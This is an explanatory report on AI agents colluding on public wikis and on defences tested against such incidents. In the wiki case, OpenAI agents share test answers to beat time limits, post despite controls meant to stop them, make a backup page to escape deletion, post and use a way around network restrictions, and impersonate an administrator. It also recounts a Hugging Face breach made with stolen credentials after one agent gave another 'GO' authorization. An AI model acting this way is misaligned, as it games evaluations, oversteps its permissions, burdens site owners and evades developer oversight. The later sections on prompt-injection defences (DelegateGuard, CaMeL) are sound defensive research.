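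One analysis agent described how an agent had used stolen credentials to submit malicious code to Hugging Face under a harmless-looking description, but did not make clear that this was deceptive. The team asked a second analysis agent to review the case, and it suggested that the behaviour might be less worrying than it appeared because the agent had obtained approval from the board.

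## The German wiki case

In late August 2026, a small team of researchers found messages that OpenAI agents had left on public websites. Most were on DseWiki, a 25-year-old German-language wiki for programmers that people had edited about 20 times in the previous decade. Anyone could read these messages, whereas the investigators of the package-server case could read only the records that OpenAI gave them. Sydney Von Arx, Cormac Slade Byrd, Spencer Kitts and Thomas Larsen published the team's findings on 4 September in collusion.wiki's *Discovery of a new OpenAI agent message board*.

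### Five questions against the clock

The agents had to look up facts online, such as how common cancer is in Iowa. Each agent usually got five questions, one at a time. In one example, an agent had 15 minutes and 44 seconds to answer the first question and then waited 43 minutes and 30 seconds for the next. While it waited, it could search the web and run experiments, but it didn't know what the next question would be.

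From the second question on, agents had far less time to answer, according to dpa-AFX's *OpenAI-KI missbrauchte deutschsprachiges Wiki für Austausch*. *Agents coordinating without being told to*, a blog post by the company noze, quotes a message in which an agent mentions a limit of 13 seconds. That is very little time to search a statistics website, so knowing the question in advance helped a great deal.

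Some agents got questions that others had already answered. Suppose agent A gets a question about Ohio at noon and posts it on the wiki with the answer. Agent B, an hour behind on the same series, can find the post while it waits and have the answer ready when the question arrives. A gains nothing from its own post, but may already have used posts by agents ahead of it.

One agent listed the states it had seen so far (Massachusetts, Connecticut, Michigan, West Virginia) and asked any agent further along to add the next one. Another warned that an agent's session would probably end as soon as it gave its last answer, so it should post the result on the wiki before answering.

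The researchers don't know whether the task was part of training or a test. Looking up cancer rates requires no hacking, so the case can't be explained as a cybersecurity test that went beyond its intended limits. Ars Technica's *OpenAI agents discussed ways to escape their sandbox on public wiki* (2026) nevertheless describes the task as probably a test of hacking ability.

OpenAI's controls let the agents read the web but were supposed to stop them from posting. Quirks in some older sites made posting possible anyway. DseWiki accepts edits from anyone, and nothing in the requests showed that OpenAI had limited the agents to reading.

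The agents had no better information about one another. A post signed "OpenAIResearcher" could have come from another agent or from a stranger posting a false answer or a prompt injection, and the wiki offered no way to check.

### From lists of links to a message board

The earliest attempt the researchers found to edit a public wiki was on 11 May, on a different site. The agents first succeeded in writing to DseWiki on 24 May, starting with lists of links useful for their tasks. A moderator noticed the pages on 2 June and cleaned them up as spam, according to Willison's *OpenAI’s rogue agents were caught communicating via public wikis* (2026).

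Activity jumped on 16 June. The agents began writing to one another directly and made about 13,000 edits over the next week. On 19 June one agent noticed that somebody was deleting pages in alphabetical order, so it made a backup page whose name started with ZZZ, which would be among the last deleted. The next day an agent posted a way around OpenAI's network restrictions, and 14 minutes later another claimed to have used it successfully.

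The edits stopped abruptly on 22 June, after activity on 26 of the previous 30 days. The only later edits, on 1 and 2 July, concerned a different topic.

Nobody outside OpenAI knows how so many agents ended up on the same obscure wiki. Willison suggests that the agents were in training and that rewards for using the wiki made later versions of the model more likely to go there. The post by noze suggests that the agents made the same choice because they were so similar, like strangers who all go to the same landmark when they have to meet in a city but haven't arranged a place. The jump three weeks after the first successful edit fits the training explanation slightly better, but OpenAI may have launched more agents that week.

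### Why the counts differ

Von Arx and her colleagues counted about 18,000 posts across all the sites they found. About 17,000 of these were on DseWiki, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026). In Reuters' *OpenAI agents hijacked German website in previously undisclosed AI breakout this spring*, Seetharaman and Satter reported "more than 15,000" posts on DseWiki alone, which is consistent with 17,000. NDTV Profit changed this to "nearly 15,000" in its rewrite of the Reuters story. Ars Technica and dpa-AFX placed all 18,000 posts on the German wiki.

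The true total may be somewhat higher, because some of the sites don't keep very short edits and a few deleted pages are lost. The number of agents is much less certain. The posts appeared under more than 3,700 names, about five posts per name, but one agent could have used several names, and several agents could have shared one.

Estimates of how many other sites the agents used vary more widely, and the evidence for those sites is much weaker than for DseWiki. When Satter and Seetharaman compared the work of six investigators and groups on 9 September, Andrew Yoon of the nonprofit CivAI had counted 18 previously undisclosed sites and Von Arx's group 23. Everyone the reporters spoke to agreed that there were more than 10. The investigators had looked for usernames, strings of text and obscure questions that also appeared on the German wiki. Volunteers on a chat server called Swarmchasers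 had traced likely agent activity to at least 14 sites, but Axios' *Researchers playing rogue AI agent hide-and-seek on the open web* (2026) reports that most of these finds were only a handful of posts and that nobody had yet traced most of the new sites to any company.

### Whose agents were they?

Before OpenAI said anything, the researchers had to infer who ran the agents from several clues.

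| Clue | Other possible explanation | Strength as evidence of OpenAI's involvement |
|---|---|---|
| About half the names referred to OpenAI | Anyone can choose any name | Weak |
| About 98.5% of the edits came from Microsoft Azure addresses | Many other companies rent computers from Azure | Weak |
| The agents worked at great speed on questions typical of AI tests | Another AI company could run similar tests | Weak, though strong evidence that they were AI agents |
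| Visitors from OpenAI's network appeared on 21 June, and the edits stopped the next day | Staff could have come across posts that named their company, and the timing could be a coincidence | Fairly strong |

An account name proves little on this wiki, since the agents created an account with almost the same name as one of its administrators. But any other explanation would have to account for all four clues at once, so the researchers had good grounds for their conclusion even before OpenAI confirmed it on 5 September.

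OpenAI confirmed that the agents were its own but, according to dpa-AFX, did not comment on details such as the false administrator account. The number of posts, the timeline and the explanation for the sharing still come from outsiders.

The visits also suggest that some people at OpenAI knew about the wiki in June. On 26 June, 15 days before agents broke into Hugging Face, the wiki received visits from 33 addresses linked to the company. The researchers infer that OpenAI discovered the board and shut the agents down. This is probable, though the run could have ended on schedule. Two people familiar with the matter told Seetharaman and Satter in September that OpenAI officials had learned of the incident "weeks ago", which sounds later than June. Both accounts could be true if the staff who visited the wiki did not tell senior officials. OpenAI did not say in its statement when it found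 out.

### One group or two?

Von Arx and her colleagues think the wiki agents were probably a separate group from those on OpenAI's package server. Fortune (2026) points out that the wiki agents had permission to use the web, whereas the agents that attacked Hugging Face had to break out of a closed environment to reach it. The two groups also had different tasks. An OpenAI spokesperson told Reuters that the wiki activity had nothing to do with Hugging Face, although the company had an interest in presenting the two cases as unrelated.

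The difference in web access is weaker evidence than it seems, because agents on the package server had found a way to the internet by 26 May, three weeks before the wiki became busy, so some of them could have reached it. The two cases also began at almost the same time. The first known attempt to edit a wiki was on 11 May, and the note asking for a protein database was written on 12 May. In *OpenAI and the Wiki Incident*, Mowshowitz (2026) thinks the wiki explains where a "zz" prefix came from, which he treats as a missing piece in understanding the later events.

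OpenAI therefore probably launched the two groups separately, for different purposes. It is much less clear that the groups learned to coordinate independently of each other. They may have run on the same model or on models with similar training, and the wiki posts can't show whether they did.

### What public posts leave out

The researchers rebuilt deleted pages from the wiki's edit history, removed personal information and put the data online. Willison turned the data into a searchable database on the day the report came out. Readers can use the posts to check the claim that the agents began writing to one another on 16 June, but they cannot look at the package-server records. OpenAI had no say in which weeks the researchers covered or how they worded their findings.

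But the researchers had no access to the agents' chain of thought, so they could see only what an agent decided to post on the wiki. In the package-server case, Redwood Research could quote the private reasoning, beginning "OH MY GOD!", of an agent that had just found the message board. A wiki post requesting the next state in a series shows what information the agent wanted, but not whether it realised that OpenAI would object. An agent that read the wiki and decided not to use it would have left no post, so the public data can't show how often this happened.

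They also can't show whether the posts raised the agents' scores. The agents very probably shared answers to finish within the time limit. That explanation fits the task and many of the messages, but it is still an inference. The researchers use "colluded" to mean that the agents cooperated to gain an advantage in a way their developers had not intended, whether or not anyone lost as a result.

A site's owner can see more than an outsider, including visits by agents that only read pages. The Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, looked for similar activity on its own sites and published the results on 20 October in *Des agents « voyous » d’OpenAI détectés dans des projets Wikimédia* (2026). It found edits that it attributes to OpenAI agents, almost all of them tests on practice pages, as well as millions of automated requests for data. Some agents had also kept notes about their tasks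 in a public notepad that the foundation hosts.

The foundation found no evidence that agents had used its systems to coordinate. Having a place to write is evidently not enough for agents to create a message board. They also have to find each other's notes and have some use for them, as the wiki agents did when their questions overlapped.

### OpenAI's response

When Reuters asked about the findings before publication, OpenAI said it couldn't respond because neither Reuters nor the researchers would show it the report. It also denied a claim by people familiar with the matter that its legal advisers had resisted a wider investigation. Lukasz Olejnik of King's College London considered the agents' efforts to tamper with the wiki to be attempted hacking, which OpenAI disputed.

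In its statement the next day, OpenAI acknowledged what it called the "wiki incident". It said it had historically treated misalignment, meaning behaviour its developers did not intend, as a research question to discuss in scientific publications. It had handled the Hugging Face attack as a security breach and disclosed it promptly. OpenAI accepted that it needed to disclose more and promised a framework within weeks for reporting such incidents.

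The distinction makes sense for odd behaviour that stays inside a laboratory. It doesn't work well here because the agents were filling up somebody else's website, and a research publication months later would not have helped the owner deal with it.

OpenAI may have had a legal duty to report the case in Europe. The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable models to report serious incidents to the AI Office within 15 days, or two days for the gravest. The European Commission confirmed on 7 September that it had received a report about the wiki, but wouldn't say when it arrived (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI's AI agents secretly used a German wiki website*). Without that date, outsiders can't tell whether OpenAI met the deadline.

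On 9 September OpenAI said that a broader review had so far found no other activity "matching the severity or scale of Hugging Face". This is not very reassuring, because it doesn't rule out other incidents like the wiki case, which didn't match Hugging Face either.

### Cleaning up

The wiki's administrator had not agreed to any of this. Lacsina reports in *AI agents found an abandoned corner of the internet* that for five days in June he deleted about 100 pages a day while the agents created about 400. At those rates, the wiki would have gained about 1,500 unwanted pages. The agents also replaced its front page with their own collection of links.

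The operator of the nearly disused wiki had no way to report the problem to whoever ran the agents, and he couldn't be sure who that was. Deleting pages did little good because the agents could post new ones faster than he could remove them. A large company could have blocked the traffic or assigned staff to the clean-up, but he had only his own time and spent hours on it.

Helmut Leitner, a retired software developer in Austria, hosts DseWiki and five other affected wikis. He told Reuters that responsibility lay with "the people and organizations behind it" and not with the AI. OpenAI had not contacted him by the time Reuters took its findings to the company, more than 11 weeks after visitors from OpenAI's network first appeared on the wiki. A few hours later, OpenAI sent him an unsigned e-mail about the incident. He said the e-mail fell "considerably short" of what he had expected.

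## Tests of defences

The operator of the German wiki could only delete pages after agents had written them. Defences on the agents' side can block an action before it happens, and researchers have begun to test them on groups of agents.

*DelegateGuard*, from a team at Ho Chi Minh City University of Technology, describes a program that stands between agents and everything they can act on. Whenever an agent tries to send data, store it or hand over work, the program decides whether to allow the attempt by comparing it with a permission the program issued earlier. The language model is not involved in the decision.

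### A confidential contract

Suppose a user asks an orchestrator to summarise a confidential contract, and the orchestrator delegates the formatting to a worker agent. A trusted component called the adapter first turns the user's request into a permission, using a template for that kind of task. The permission specifies its holder, its purpose, the kinds of data it covers, what the holder may do with the data and where the holder may send it. It also limits how many more times agents can pass the work on.

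The orchestrator can then issue the worker a narrower permission to transform and send the text, only for formatting and only to the user. DelegateGuard does not create a permission that is broader than its parent in any respect.

An attacker has planted a sentence in the contract telling agents to send its confidential terms to an outside address. The worker agent tries to send the terms to that address and the summary to the user. DelegateGuard runs the same six checks on each attempt.

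| Check | Summary to the user | Terms to an outside address |
|---|---|---|
| Does this agent hold the permission? | Yes | Yes |
| Is the purpose within the permitted one? | Yes | Yes |
| Does the permission include sending? | Yes | Yes |
| Does it cover this kind of data? | Yes | Yes |
| Does it list this destination? | Yes | No |
| Is every permission above it still active? | Yes | Yes |
| Result | Permitted | Refused |

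DelegateGuard refuses an action if any check fails, so it doesn't have to recognise the planted sentence as an attack. If the user cancels the task, the last check fails for every agent below the orchestrator, including a worker that starts late.

In the fourth check, the software that fetches a document labels it, for instance as a confidential contract, and the label is supposed to stay with the data when agents copy it into shared memory. This could stop two agents that are each safe on their own from leaking a client's address through a shared folder, provided the label also stays when an agent summarises the file.

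### What the checks stopped

The team tested DelegateGuard on five office tasks: sorting e-mail, scheduling, summarising a contract, reviewing code and updating a customer record. The first two result columns below come from runs with scripted agents. The last column comes from ten extra cases in which an agent acted after the user had cancelled the task or sent the wrong kind of data to a permitted destination.

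| Defence | Attacked runs that leaked | Legitimate tasks completed | Extra cases let through |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 73% | 100% | 10 of 10 |
| List of allowed destinations | 20% | 100% | 10 of 10 |
| Labels on data | 20% | 100% | 10 of 10 |
| Block every message containing the secret | 0% | 20% | None |
| DelegateGuard | 20% | 100% | None |

A plain list of allowed destinations prevented as many leaks as DelegateGuard in the main test. DelegateGuard did better only in the ten extra cases, and five of those depend on correct labels. The paper is inconsistent about who controls the labels. In its design, agents cannot remove them, but in its attack tests, the program relies on labels the agent declares.

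When a small language model, Qwen2.5-7B, replaced the scripts, DelegateGuard cut leaks from 38 of 45 attacked runs to 9, and the agents completed all 45 legitimate runs. With DelegateGuard, all nine attacked code-review runs leaked, and none of the attacked runs in the other four tasks did. The code reviewer's permitted destination was a public comment, which an attacker can read. The 20% leak rate therefore depends on the choice of tasks, and a set with two public destinations out of five might have produced about 40%.

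The paper's formal proposition explains the code-review result. DelegateGuard's decision depends on the holder h, purpose p, operation o, labels L, destination s and the chain of permissions. It doesn't depend on what the message says or how long it is. A harmless comment and a comment containing a secret can therefore present the same values:

(h, p, o, L, s)

If DelegateGuard permits one, it must permit the other, and then anyone who can read the destination can read the secret. Gallo's proof about requested and unrequested payments has the same form.

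The proposition is narrower than the paper suggests. It proves that these checks fail at permitted public destinations, but not that they are sufficient elsewhere. It also applies only to secrets whose labels the permission covers or whose labels have been lost. A separate argument guarantees that every transfer DelegateGuard permits traces back to the user's original permission through a chain that is still active and was never widened. That guarantee holds only if every action passes through DelegateGuard, and it is useful only if the adapter wrote the right original permission.

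The defence depends heavily on the adapter. When the team added one outside address to the original permission, as a busy administrator might for convenience, 30 of 45 attacks succeeded. Some permissions that were too narrow, such as those that left out sending, blocked every legitimate task. Each check takes only a microsecond or two, so writing accurate permissions is likely to be most of the work. That was easy in this test because the team knew each task's one legitimate destination in advance.

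### An approval that the policy overrules

Safin and colleagues tested a similar check on their agent pipeline, where a compromised Validator had forged approvals to get the Executor to carry out every unsafe action. They then gave the Executor two checks of its own. The first requires a signed token that is valid for one task and one use. The second looks up the action in a written policy and uses nothing the other agents have written.

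Suppose the policy lets the Executor read a set of e-mail records but not delete them. A compromised Validator that has stolen the signing key approves both actions and signs a token for each. Both tokens pass the first check, but the policy then allows the reading and blocks the deletion.

Although the Validator remained compromised throughout, turning on both checks cut the share of unsafe tasks executed from 100% to 0% and blocked no legitimate tasks. Safin and colleagues also tested each check alone against an attacker who held the signing key, using one random seed. The token alone stopped no unsafe tasks, while the policy alone stopped all of them. A signature shows where an approval came from, so it doesn't help once an attacker can sign. The team didn't test an attacker without the key, against whom the token should be more useful.

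The drop to 0% was almost inevitable, because the first policy repeated the labels that the team used to mark each task as safe or unsafe. A second policy, written by hand without those labels, gave the same result, but the same people wrote it, and it agreed with the labels on all 60 tasks. The experiment shows that an Executor can enforce a correct policy when the agent above it has failed, but it didn't measure how often a company would write a correct policy.

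The policy could not stop the Validator from blocking legitimate tasks when its input included a false claim of approval. Safin and colleagues added another model to remove such claims before they reached the Validator, and wrongful refusals fell from 49.1% to 7.4%. The Validator also began to approve about 4% of unsafe tasks, but the policy refused all of these.

### Planning before reading

CaMeL, introduced by Debenedetti and colleagues in 2025, is designed to keep untrusted text from choosing an agent's actions. A planning model receives the user's request and writes a short program that lists the steps. A second model reads e-mails, web pages and files but can't use tools. Ordinary software then runs the program and, according to *CaMeLoT* (2026), tags each value with its source and who may read it. A malicious e-mail can change the wording of a summary but can't add a payment to the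 plan.

This protection can fail when one CaMeL agent gives work to another, as Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) showed in *Can CaMeLs Talk?* In their test, three agents used CaMeL as designed. An orchestrator obtained job applicants' details from a database agent and asked a notification agent to send a colleague a summary of them. The orchestrator's planning model never saw the details, but the summary became part of the notification agent's instructions. That agent's planning model therefore treated an outsider's text in the summary as a request from its user and added a step that sent the details to the outsider.

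Their remedy, multi-CaMeL, divides each message between agents into two parts, one for instructions and one for anything that came from a tool. The receiving agent's planning model can't see the second part, and the software rejects a message if the instructions depend on a tool's output. At the surveying firm, the e-mail agent could tell the bookkeeping agent to check an invoice, but the supplier's words would be in the second part and couldn't become part of the bookkeeping agent's plan.

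Peters-Gill and colleagues tested both versions on office, banking, chat and travel tasks, which an orchestrator divided among two to four sub-agents. The table shows how often prompt injections succeeded in 949 attacked runs per model and setting.

| Model | No CaMeL | CaMeL in each agent | Multi-CaMeL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 1.5% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| GPT-4.1 | 36.1% | 0.5% | 0.0% |
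| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 24.6% | 0.4% | 0.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 2.1% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Average | 12.9% | 0.2% | 0.0% |

Most of the improvement came from protecting the agents individually. The percentages in the middle column correspond to about nine successful attacks in 4,745 runs, so multi-CaMeL's measured benefit is small. But all of those attacks crossed from one agent to another by a route that multi-CaMeL blocks, which is a better reason to use it than the difference in averages.

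Peters-Gill and colleagues also repeated Naik and colleagues' personnel database attack on agents that used CaMeL, and it failed in all five trials. CaMeL's design gives reason to expect this result, but five trials add little evidence, because an attack that worked 2% of the time would fail five times in a row about 90% of the time.

On 112 tasks about industrial equipment, using CaMeL in each agent substantially lowered the completion rate, by an average of 21.6 percentage points, and multi-CaMeL lowered it by another 3.2. For the two strongest models, GPT-5.5 and Claude Fable 5, the losses were 13.4 and 0.85 points. Agents mostly failed because the planning model has to write the whole program before it sees any data. Unlike an ordinary agent, a CaMeL agent that finds a file missing can look elsewhere only if its plan already includes that possibility. In several runs, a sub-agent returned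 data for the wrong machine or period, and the parent agent used it without detecting the error.

Without CaMeL, GPT-5.5 resisted every attack in these tests, so adding CaMeL brought this drawback with no measured gain in security. Peters-Gill and colleagues warn against treating the model as immune, since stronger attacks might succeed.

Peters-Gill and colleagues' guarantee for multi-CaMeL covers only agents arranged in a tree, where each agent takes instructions from one parent. It doesn't cover shared memory or agents that write to one another as equals, so it excludes a common folder and OpenAI's package server. *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) also shows that the software that tracks untrusted values can miss an untrusted value's influence when that value decides which branch of a program runs. Peters-Gill and colleagues acknowledge that multi-CaMeL inherits this fault.

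*CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) adapts the approach to agents that operate a screen, and notes that separating planning from reading doesn't necessarily prevent an attacker from manipulating the data a plan uses. For example, a web page that can't add a payment might still supply the wrong account number for a payment the user wanted.

### A profile, login and folder for each agent

A simpler defence is to have agents share less. If the surveying firm's purchasing agent had its own browser profile, a hostile supplier's page couldn't use it to get into the firm's bank account, because that profile would contain no bank session. Separate credentials would also let the owner trace and suspend each agent individually.

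None of the studies discussed here measures how far separate profiles, credentials and folders reduce failures, or how much work they require. The closest thing to a test is the July rebuild of OpenAI's package server. The company removed the shared login, but the agents still shared a server, and they had a new message board the day after tests resumed.

OpenAI has since decided to run high-risk code in separate virtual machines behind two independent layers of network controls. It is also isolating, restricting or replacing the services those machines can reach. These changes address the weakness more directly than removing the login did, but the company gives no figures for their effect.

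In many offices, complete separation would defeat the purpose of having several agents. The surveying firm's bookkeeping agent needs the invoices that the e-mail agent receives. The owner could set up a folder where the e-mail agent can only add files and the bookkeeping agent can only read them, but the shortened note saying "pay early" would still get through. Separation limits which accounts a misled agent can reach, but it does much less to keep an agent from being misled.

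Anthropic's experiments with swarms suggest that isolating agents harms performance more on some tasks than on others. It might do little harm in bug-hunting, where separate agents did about as well per token as a swarm on the same code. But agents that each held part of the evidence for a decision couldn't have done the task properly without communicating. Anthropic didn't design either experiment to test isolation as a defence.

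### OpenAI's hundredfold reduction

After the attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI built a test of how often its models try to compromise infrastructure outside their task during ExploitGym. It reported in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) that this rate can fall more than a hundredfold when the models run with the software and system prompt (standing instructions) used in its products, rather than the shorter, generic instructions it uses to evaluate research models.

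The result is striking for a change that involves no retraining, but it is OpenAI's own account of experiments that its technical report calls preliminary. OpenAI doesn't give the starting rate, the number of runs or the separate effects of the prompt and the software. One passage of the technical report attributes the reduction to the ChatGPT set-up, and another to the set-up for Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. The outside investigators from METR and Redwood Research didn't assess OpenAI's response.

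The starting rate matters because agents can share what they find. If half of 1,200 agents would otherwise attack infrastructure, a hundredfold reduction would still leave six. On the package server, one agent could post a way out that hundreds of others then used. OpenAI's test measured attacks on infrastructure but didn't measure coordination, so it doesn't show whether the same prompt would stop agents from building a message board.

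During the Hugging Face attack, one agent hesitated to run unauthorised code until another wrote "GO" on the board with a six-minute deadline. The first agent then wrote, "Wow crucial: GO authorization arrived!" and continued. OpenAI says it is also building training environments that teach its models to "distrust unauthorized instructions", and that it wants them to withstand manipulation through unverified channels. It has published no results from this training.

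Kovacs (2026), in *OpenAI Agents Coordinated via Makeshift Message Board Ahead of Hugging Face Hack*, describes the aim as distrust of instructions that other agents send outside sanctioned channels. That would cover the message board, but not an orchestrator that uses the proper channel and leaves out the owner's read-only limit, even though its instruction is also unauthorised.

OpenAI trains its models to rank instructions by source, with the system first, then the developer, the user and finally tool output. The company says this makes models more resistant to prompt injection. But a message from another agent has no obvious place in the ranking. An orchestrator receives a sub-agent's reply as tool output, while the sub-agent usually receives the orchestrator's message as if it came from a user.

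### Attackers who adapt

An attacker who knows about a defence can change tactics until something works, and none of these studies tested that fully. *DelegateGuard* came closest, with 26 attacks its team wrote with knowledge of the rules. Some stayed within the permissions an agent already had, for example by sending a secret without its label. The list was fixed, and no attacker used the refusals to devise new attacks, although the paper calls this adversary adaptive. DelegateGuard let three of the 26 through, all in code review.

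Safin and colleagues strengthened their attacker by giving it the signing key, but the false approval they used was conspicuous, and their filtering model detected it easily. They warn against assuming that the filter would also succeed against an adaptive attacker. Peters-Gill and colleagues used a benchmark's existing attacks, and point to a large public competition in which people found successful attacks on every leading model tested. OpenAI's hundredfold figure doesn't involve an outside attacker.

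This omission matters less for some defences than for others. Safin and colleagues' policy does not take the documents that agents retrieve as input, so rewording them cannot change its decision. An attacker would have to find an action that the policy wrongly permits, or a way around the check. A system prompt does not guarantee this, because the model still processes the hostile text when choosing what to do.

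### Agents that stay within their permissions

Even a check that nobody can bypass has little effect on collusion that requires no extra permission. In the surveying firm's toner case, the purchasing agent is allowed to order toner and the bookkeeping agent is allowed to approve orders. DelegateGuard would find the right holder, purpose, operation, data and destination each time. These values are the same whether the bookkeeping agent approves an order honestly or in return for a favour, and the program does not check the agent's reason for approving, so the reasoning behind the paper's proposition applies here too.

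Authorisation stops colluding agents from gaining powers that none of them has. *DelegateGuard* tested a pair in which one agent wrote a secret to shared memory and the other tried to forward it. The second agent couldn't send the secret to an outside address because its permission didn't cover outside addresses. A similar check on every outgoing request could have kept OpenAI's agents away from Hugging Face. Keeping them off their first message board would have been harder, because they built it with the login OpenAI had issued for installing packages. Anthropic's pricing agents needed no extra access either, because setting prices was their job.

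The surveying firm's owner could still limit the damage. A monthly cap on toner spending, enforced by the bank, would work regardless of why the agents order toner. She could also stop rating both agents on how many jobs they close without a query, which would remove the benefit they get from approving each other's work. None of these studies tested either kind of measure against colluding agents or measured how much any defence reduces collusion.

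Blocking all contact between the agents would prevent the toner deal, but it would also stop them from filing invoices. In *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents*, the Cooperative AI Foundation expects this balance between useful cooperation and collusion to be difficult to strike. It is even harder when the agents belong to different companies. Reid and colleagues point out that some failures arise from interactions that no single organisation's controls can reach. If the firm's pricing agent settled on a common price with a competitor's agent, the owner could restrict only her own agent, and she would still have to let it set prices.
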